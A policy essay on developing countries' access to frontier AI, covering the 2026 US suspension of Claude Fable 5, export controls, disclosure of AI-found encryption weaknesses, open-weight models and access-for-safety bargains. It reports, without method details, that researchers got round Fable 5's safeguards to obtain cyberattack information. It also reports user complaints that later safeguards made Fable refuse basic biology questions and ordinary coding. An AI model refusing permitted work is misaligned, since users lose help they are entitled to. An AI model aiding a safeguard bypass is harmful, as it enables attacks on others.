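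Pérez-Cruz's *A Mythos moment?*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence in the financial system, but that the costs may favour attackers. The effect on the whole system then depends partly on who has the best tools and enough computing power to run them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American companies for their security.

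That exclusion was only partial, because GPT-5.5 was on general release and a Ugandan engineer could probably have used it as a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. But a public model's safeguards can block a defender's request as readily as an attacker's, because the two often look alike. OpenAI placed fewer restrictions on defenders whose identity it had verified, but this helps only those who can pass the checks.

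Access is also of little use to an organisation that can't fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic reports that finding flaws has become so fast that the hardest part is now checking, reporting and fixing them. A ministry with two programmers might receive a list of 400 problems and fix ten. It would lose little from being excluded, whereas Capitec, which has staff to act on the results, could lose a lot.

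### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Mythos 5, available only to a limited group of users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order didn't require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, but it did so to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

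The government cited national security without giving Anthropic the details in writing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack. The researchers had therefore found a way around safeguards meant to make the model safe for general release.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any such method. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical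 facts.

Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But if other public models gave the same help, taking away Fable 5 would have done little to reduce misuse. Before release, AISI and outside testers had spent thousands of hours with Anthropic trying to defeat the safeguards, and found no method that worked across a wide range of attacks.

Nationality was a poor way to decide who could use Fable 5. The order barred Kenyan hospitals and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices, but not American criminals. Governments often use nationality because they can investigate and punish their own citizens more easily than foreigners. That reason has some merit, but a developer can already watch for abuse and close accounts anywhere in the world.

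On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users then complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. Even so, the safeguards dealt with the risky requests directly and let people of every nationality use the model for everything else.

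In South Africa, the order affected a start-up called Siglia within hours. Its co-founder, Dewald van Staden, told TechCentral that he had 275 software agents building products for corporate clients when he last checked on the Friday, and that all had stopped by Sunday morning. He called the order a complete embargo on top-tier AI and compared it to the pandemic, when rich countries hoarded vaccines and left Africa at the back of the queue.

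The comparison is only partly fair. American customers lost Fable 5 too, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout. Siglia could have reduced its losses by setting its agents to switch to another model automatically. But Van Staden was right that a South African business had no part in the decision and nobody to appeal to. For a hospital, even one night without a working system could be dangerous.

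Fanie van Rooyen, the TechCentral editor who interviewed him, concluded that South Africa should invest in open-source models that no foreign government can switch off, and treat AI chips as a strategic asset. He also warned that American restrictions would push developing countries towards China. If he is right, the restrictions would harm the United States' own security, and a comparison of only misuse and lost access leaves out that harm.

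### Export rules in Washington and Beijing

The American rule of November 2026 targeted China's access to computing power. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

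A data centre in Malaysia may have to choose between Chinese customers and the newest American chips. If it gives up the Chinese customers, it might offer the spare capacity to local firms at a lower price, or it might lose the income that justified building the centre.

The rule could also slow Chinese releases, as it reportedly has at Zhipu. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. African developers would then wait longer for a better free model, but so would criminals, which would give defenders in Africa more time too.

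China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

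The two measures would affect users in other countries differently.

| User in a third country | American chip rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre renting to Chinese AI companies | Its advanced chips may need a licence | Little direct effect |
| Ministry using a Chinese model through an app or API | Better versions may come later | Not covered |
| Hospital running open weights that are already public | Its copy keeps working | Exempt |
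| Telecoms company that wants a Chinese supplier to install a restricted model locally | Better versions may come later | The supplier may need a licence |

For now, the Chinese draft lets developing countries keep most of the AI they use. But new open-source exports would need a licence, though through a simplified process, so Beijing could later slow or refuse the release of a very capable model. A government that chose Chinese AI to escape American export controls would then depend on a Chinese licence. Using both countries' models gives some protection, unless Washington and Beijing restrict the same capability at the same time. They might well do so for models that are good at cyberattacks, which both have reason to fear.

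Neither measure requires officials to consider what a clinic in Ghana loses. The American rule is mainly meant to slow China's progress, so its supporters would see slower Chinese releases as a success. Whether it passes the test in the fourth premise therefore depends on whose losses the comparison includes.

### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each company separately find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

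The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies said they had told it promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, warned the public without giving details.

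Britain also knew more than the public did. The day after the NSA's warning, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The United States had briefed the agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

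At least one company was briefed before most governments seem to have been. Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been "briefed on something" and couldn't yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. No developing country's government appears to have said it was briefed, though some may have been in private, since governments don't usually announce such things.

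There are good reasons to tell few people about a security weakness before anyone can fix it, since a leak could help criminals everywhere. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, so briefing it early could protect people in Kenya as well as in California.

The most important part of the remedy, switching to the newer post-quantum standards, is also public. Mathematicians designed these standards to withstand future quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect them. A bank in Accra can begin switching without knowing how anyone found the weaknesses. In this respect the secrecy harms excluded countries much less than exclusion from Mythos Preview did.

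The bank can't decide which systems to change first because it doesn't know which algorithms are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Britain's target is 2031 for its most important services and 2035 for the rest, and about 70% of its internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Whitehouse compared the work to fixing the year 2000 bug, when organisations had to check software of every kind. A health ministry with a handful of technicians would benefit greatly from knowing where to start.

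Delay is harmful even if nobody can break the encryption today. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and patient records that a Kenyan clinic sends this month could still be sensitive in ten years. A government that knows the details early could also read others' messages before they upgrade their encryption. There is no evidence that the United States is doing this, but officials in other countries can't rule it out.

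The NCSC advises organisations to find out what their cloud provider plans to do. A Ghanaian ministry that rents space from a large American cloud company may get part of the upgrade automatically, while one that runs its own servers will have to do the work itself. Owning servers protects a country against a foreign cut-off but can slow its response to a new threat.

The companies also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones advancing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. That is a reason not to publish the details carelessly, but also to brief more governments soon. If another country's laboratory finds the same weaknesses, secrecy will mostly hinder defenders.

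### Open weights as insurance and as a risk

Open-weight models offer protection against another Fable 5, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading proprietary models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

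For most public services, having to use a model six months older would be only a nuisance. A model that could summarise nurses' notes in January can still do it in July. Defending a network is different because attackers may have a newer model. This kind of insurance therefore protects a clinic's daily work better than its network security.

Open weights give criminals the same permanent access, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the proprietary models in the comparison, though V4-Pro completed less of the attack. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities similar to the Astra models' to become available during 2027.

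The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier is greatest from well-resourced attackers. The hardware cost also limits how well open-weight models can insure against restricted access. A district hospital that can't afford the hardware must use a smaller model, even though a criminal group with enough money can run the largest ones.

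Tse and colleagues also note that further training to adapt a model to local needs can accidentally weaken its safeguards, even when the new data are harmless. A university that trained a model to improve its Chichewa might make it more useful but also less safe, without noticing. If the original developer later corrected a fault, the university would have to find out about the correction and install it itself.

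Because of these risks, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should apply stricter limits before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through an API, since they can't take back published weights. This seems right for models with dangerous cyber abilities. A few months' delay would do a clinic little harm, and it would give banks and telecoms companies time to repair their systems, provided they had access to a comparable tool in the meantime.

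Keeping a copy of a public model adds almost no danger, because attackers can already download it too. A health ministry can therefore keep an open-weight model as a backup without wanting developers to publish the most dangerous new models. Its security team would still need controlled access to those new models.

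## Bargains that exchange access for safety commitments

A security team in Accra that wants controlled access to the newest AI models must give the companies and governments that supply them reason to trust it. Several researchers propose agreements between states in which the supplier would guarantee access to AI models or chips and the recipient would accept safeguards, such as vetting users, protecting models from theft and allowing inspections.

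Dennis and colleagues see this as a way around a common problem with safety agreements. Every country may be better off if all follow the same rules, but each may ignore them if it fears they will hold back its own AI industry. Limiting access to countries that comply gives each one a stronger reason to follow the rules.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* calls exchanging access for safety commitments "strategic benefit sharing", because the supplier gains from it too. For example, the United States might offer allies monitored access to a private model if they act against the spread of AI weapons at home. The essay distinguishes this from sharing power, which would include handing over a frontier model's weights or giving another state a veto over releases. Most governments would be much more willing to share benefits than power.

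In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that an international agency set and monitor safeguards, and that only countries that comply be allowed to import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. These make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the restriction would not affect a hospital buying ordinary servers. Belfield thinks chips give suppliers lasting influence because each generation goes out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile it.

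*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would be closer to a threat than an offer for Ghana, which could lose products it already buys.

### Interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan et al.) proposes three ways to widen access while meeting the security and commercial concerns of the states that host frontier developers: interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance. Other proposals offer a practical mechanism for each.

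Making access to AI conditional on safety commitments is one way to align two sides' interests, so that both prefer a deal to no deal. Dennis and colleagues add that a country sure of a share in AI's benefits has less reason to rush a risky project of its own. But sharing the technology itself could bring that country close enough to the leader to make a race attractive. This is a serious concern about China and perhaps the Gulf states, but it hardly applies to Malawi.

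Participation means that recipients help write and run the rules. Adan and colleagues recommend strengthening regional bodies to give these countries more say. Dennis and colleagues suggest a forum where suppliers and recipients would settle which benefits to share, on what conditions, and what assurances suppliers must give. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, similarly said in July 2026 that trusted partners should be part of the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article. The terms could also go into a UN text. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework covering both the evaluation of frontier models and fair access, with annexes that governments would negotiate.

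Safety assurance gives the supplier evidence that the recipient is keeping its promises. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. This method would suit a bargain over chips, but a bargain over models needs other evidence, such as records of who used the model and for what.

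### When both sides gain

Suppose a health ministry can either run an open-weight model or sign a bargain for a better model from a foreign supplier. The values here are invented and cover one year:

- The supplier's model is worth 10 to the ministry, and the open-weight model is worth 4.
- The safeguards cost the ministry 3.
- The supplier gains 4 in revenue and influence by providing access. Misuse costs it 6 without safeguards and 1 with them.
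- If access stops suddenly, the ministry goes back to the open-weight model but loses 6 in the disruption.
- By cutting off access to win a concession in some other dispute, the supplier would end the year with 4.

| Outcome | Ministry | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 4 | 0 |
| Access without safeguards | 10 | −2 |
| Access with safeguards | 7 | 3 |
| Ministry pays for safeguards, then loses access | −5 | 4 |

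The ministry would like to have the model without safeguards, but the supplier would refuse because it would lose 2. With safeguards, the ministry and the supplier each gain 3 compared with no bargain.

The supplier's power to withdraw access can change the ministry's decision. If the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance of losing access, the bargain is worth 5.8 on average (90% of 7, minus 10% of 5), which is still more than the open-weight model's 4. The two options are worth the same at 25%, and above that the ministry should refuse the bargain. At 30%, for example, the bargain is worth only 3.4.

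A notice period and a tested backup would make the ministry more willing to sign. If they reduced the harm from disruption from 6 to 2, the ministry's payoff after losing access would be −1, and it could accept up to a 37.5% risk of that happening. A penalty of 2 for breaking the agreement would also help, because the supplier's payoff from breaking it would fall from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise.

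The ministry might also cheat. If it secretly skipped the safeguards, it would save 3 and have the full 10, unless the supplier found out and ended its access, which would leave it with −2. The ministry does better on average by cheating if the chance of detection is below 25%. The supplier therefore needs some power to withdraw access, since an unconditional promise would remove the ministry's main reason to comply. A sensible guarantee would allow withdrawal only after a proven breach or in a real emergency, and someone other than the supplier should decide whether either has occurred.

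The value of the alternative matters as much as the risk. If the open-weight model were worth 8, the ministry would have no reason to accept any safeguards. Open-weight models may already be good enough for summarising nurses' notes, but not for defending a network, so these bargains are most useful in cybersecurity.

Events in 2026 suggest that recipients should not treat the risk of withdrawal as negligible. The June suspension of Fable 5 came without warning, and Ya Libnan reports that the US Commerce Department can withdraw access again at its discretion. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington deciding which NATO members may use cyber-capable models. Kenya has much less influence in Washington than Britain, which probably has the most experienced testing institute outside the United States. Yet *UK to call for AI security as White House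 reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October that the White House had blocked even British officials from testing advanced American models before reversing the decision.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament, and all members promise to help one another use nuclear technology peacefully, with particular attention to developing countries. The treaty also bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept inspections of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Klein and Patrick examined this exchange in 2024 as a model for access to AI.

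The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked best against the spread of weapons. Most analysts credit it with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it might have been, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, acquired weapons, as did North Korea after leaving the treaty.

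Developing countries have received real but modest help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The IAEA supports cancer treatment, crop breeding and water research in many of them, largely with voluntary contributions from its members. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, though cost and weak electricity grids explain that better than any refusal to share the technology.

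Disarmament has been the biggest disappointment for countries that gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. All five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises still have their weapons. Dennis and colleagues write that the rules improved global security but created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious.

Both sides broke the spirit of the bargain in India's case. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology anyway, without requiring it to join the treaty. India, a large country with a valuable market, got access on easier terms than small countries that had accepted every condition. A bargain over AI could easily go the same way, with India negotiating exceptions that Rwanda would not get.

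The comparison with AI fails in several places. A power station's low-enriched uranium can't be made into a bomb without much more processing, so a supplier can share the fuel without supplying a weapon. An attacker can use a model that finds software flaws without any such extra step. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

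A cut-off can also take effect faster for AI than for nuclear fuel. Operators usually refuel a reactor every year or two, so a country that loses its fuel supplier has months to find another, whereas a hospital that uses an AI model through an API may have no time to find a replacement.

Recipients also give up different things in the two bargains. Several countries that signed the nuclear treaty could have built a bomb, so their promise mattered a great deal. A promise from Malawi not to train a dangerous frontier model would matter much less, because nobody expects it to train one. The superpowers' motives may be even harder to reproduce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the argument that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.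 The United States and China may come to see powerful AI that way, but so far each has mostly tried to limit what the other can get.

### What the biodiversity bargain delivered

Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, many developing countries were the ones granting access. The convention recognises each state's control over the plants, animals and microbes on its territory. A foreign company that wants their genetic material should get the state's consent and agree how to share the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, also requires the countries where companies and researchers use the material to take steps to ensure that these users obtained it legally.

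Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, judge that this kind of exchange has usually failed. Developing countries provide access to genetic resources but seldom receive the benefits of research that uses them, such as pandemic products. Even a signed contract may bring in little. In 2003, San communities in southern Africa signed an agreement for a share of royalties from hoodia, a plant they had long used to suppress hunger. Pfizer and later Unilever gave up on developing it, so there were few royalties to share. A promised percentage of future AI profits carries the same risk.

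The rules also have large gaps. The United States, which has a huge biotechnology industry, has never ratified the convention. Once someone publishes an organism's genetic sequence in an open database, a researcher may no longer need a sample or the consent of the country it came from. In 2024 the convention's members agreed that companies that profit from such data should pay into a fund, but the payments are voluntary.

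AI has a very similar problem. Belfield notes a comparison between genetic resources and the shared data that developers use to train models. African governments can't take back text that developers have already copied from the internet. They have more control over unpublished material, such as recordings of nurses speaking Hausa or medical test results from local clinics. If they want something in return, they need to agree the terms before they release it.

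A dispute over virus samples shows that countries can win concessions by withholding access. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because it feared that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. Four years later, the organisation's members agreed a framework under which manufacturers that receive such samples promise vaccines or other help in return. Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers needed samples of the strain that was spreading. Kenya has less leverage over an AI developer, because the developer can release its model without Kenyan data and most of its customers will never notice that the model's Swahili is worse.

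### Three ways to provide access

A country could get access through a licensed national provider. In Belfield's plan, a multinational project would securely transfer a model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. This provider could adapt the model and offer it through its own API, while inspectors made sure that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do dangerous things. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that inspection could combine automatic logs from the chips, reviews at set intervals, closer scrutiny when something looks wrong, and a graduated response.

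A licensed provider in Nairobi could keep serving Kenyan hospitals even if the developer closed its foreign accounts. The supplier could still revoke the licence or refuse the next version. It might also be able to disable the chips remotely, since Belfield considers remote enforcement as a feature of future hardware. A guarantee of access would have to cover remote disabling too.

Security would be the hardest condition to meet. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At level three, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff from stealing its model. No AI company had reached that level in 2024, so a provider in Nairobi would need better protection than the leading developers had then, against attackers who now have far better tools. A few well-protected regional providers seem more realistic than one in every country.

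Vetted access for defenders is simpler, and Anthropic and OpenAI already offer forms of it. Having more than one supplier helps. Ya Libnan reports that in July the European Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it was still negotiating for Mythos. To make this a bargain between states, companies could publish their criteria and reserve places for central banks and regional response teams, and governments could promise to investigate anyone who misused an account.

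Suppliers have a selfish reason to agree, because criminals can use a hacked bank in Accra to attack others. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit even with China, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites.

The most ambitious design is a multinational project whose members build a frontier model together and share its use. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, urge the G7 to start one with "like-minded economies", beginning with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. How well joint ownership guarantees access depends on who makes the decisions. In Belfield's version, the United States would probably decide, and would consult its partners or simply inform them. Partners could object or leave, but those that left would lose access. The likely founders in this version are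 rich American allies, and Belfield raises the question of what the Global South could bargain with only in a footnote.

| Design | What a country gets | What it accepts | How it could lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed national provider | A frontier model running on its own territory | Inspections, strict security and limits on adapting the model | The supplier revokes the licence or withholds new versions |
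| Vetted access for defenders | Accounts with fewer restrictions for named teams | Identity checks and monitoring | The supplier closes the accounts |
| Multinational project | A share in the use of a jointly built model | Its share of the cost and common security rules | The leading member overrules or excludes it |

For most developing countries, vetted access is the best place to start. It needs no new data centre and could begin within months, and a failure would affect one team instead of every hospital. But it would do little for a clinic or a school. Bioni and colleagues also call for enforceable access guarantees, with binding rights and clauses to keep services running. These could strengthen any of the three designs. G7 leaders seem to be considering something narrower, since in June they discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's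 *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

### Dependence, weak bargaining power and verification

Critics worry that the conditions attached to these bargains would deepen the dependence the bargains are supposed to reduce. Dennis and colleagues describe how a supplier could let a country build its public services around a model and then threaten to withdraw it. A supplier could also impose new trade controls so that it can offer relief from them. Some conditions might have little to do with safety, such as a duty to use only the supplier's cloud or a ban on developing rival models. Climate policy has precedents, as many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol came with intellectual property clauses that stopped recipients from adapting the technology.

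Current American policy partly supports this worry. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a part of the American AI export programme that would integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. Those companies may gain customers and skills, but they would find it harder to switch to another supplier.

The reply is that countries without a bargain are already dependent, as the South African start-up found when it lost access to Fable 5. A written agreement could limit the conditions to safety, let the recipient use other suppliers, and require the supplier to hand over data in a format that another system can read. I expect a supplier would resist some of these terms, so the reply holds only if the recipient can refuse a bad agreement. Openly shared resources make refusal easier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial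 AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes public infrastructure with efficient models and multilingual data, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines.

Most recipients have little to withhold, so they have little power to turn down bad terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij see India as a possible champion for them, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand access on its own terms. But India may negotiate only for itself.

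Smaller countries can't offer suppliers a large market, but suppliers need those countries' police and regulators to investigate misuse. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) adds that countries forced to fight for a voice may become suspicious and withhold their support from global rules. Developing countries could also offer test results in local languages. This would not persuade the United States to hand over a model's weights, but it might well win accounts for a few dozen security teams. Countries could ask for more if they negotiated as a region.

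The remaining objection is that safeguards are hard to verify. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while it secretly worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s. It escaped detection partly because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Inspections also take a long time to set up. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. Developers would release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

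Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. How easily a supplier can check on a recipient depends on what the supplier shares. With an API, the developer can see the requests itself, so a bargain over vetted accounts needs almost no inspections abroad. Chips are harder to monitor, but inspectors can count them and check a random sample. Weights are the hardest, because one undetected copy is enough to defeat the safeguards. Suppliers can therefore start with accounts and withhold weights until a recipient has shown that it can protect them.

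A developer that monitors every request from a recipient might learn which flaws a central bank has found in its own systems, or read patients' notes. The agreement should limit what the developer keeps and who, including its home government, may see it. Recipients would also need a way to check on the developer. A ministry could catch an unannounced switch to a weaker model by running the same test questions every week and comparing the answers.
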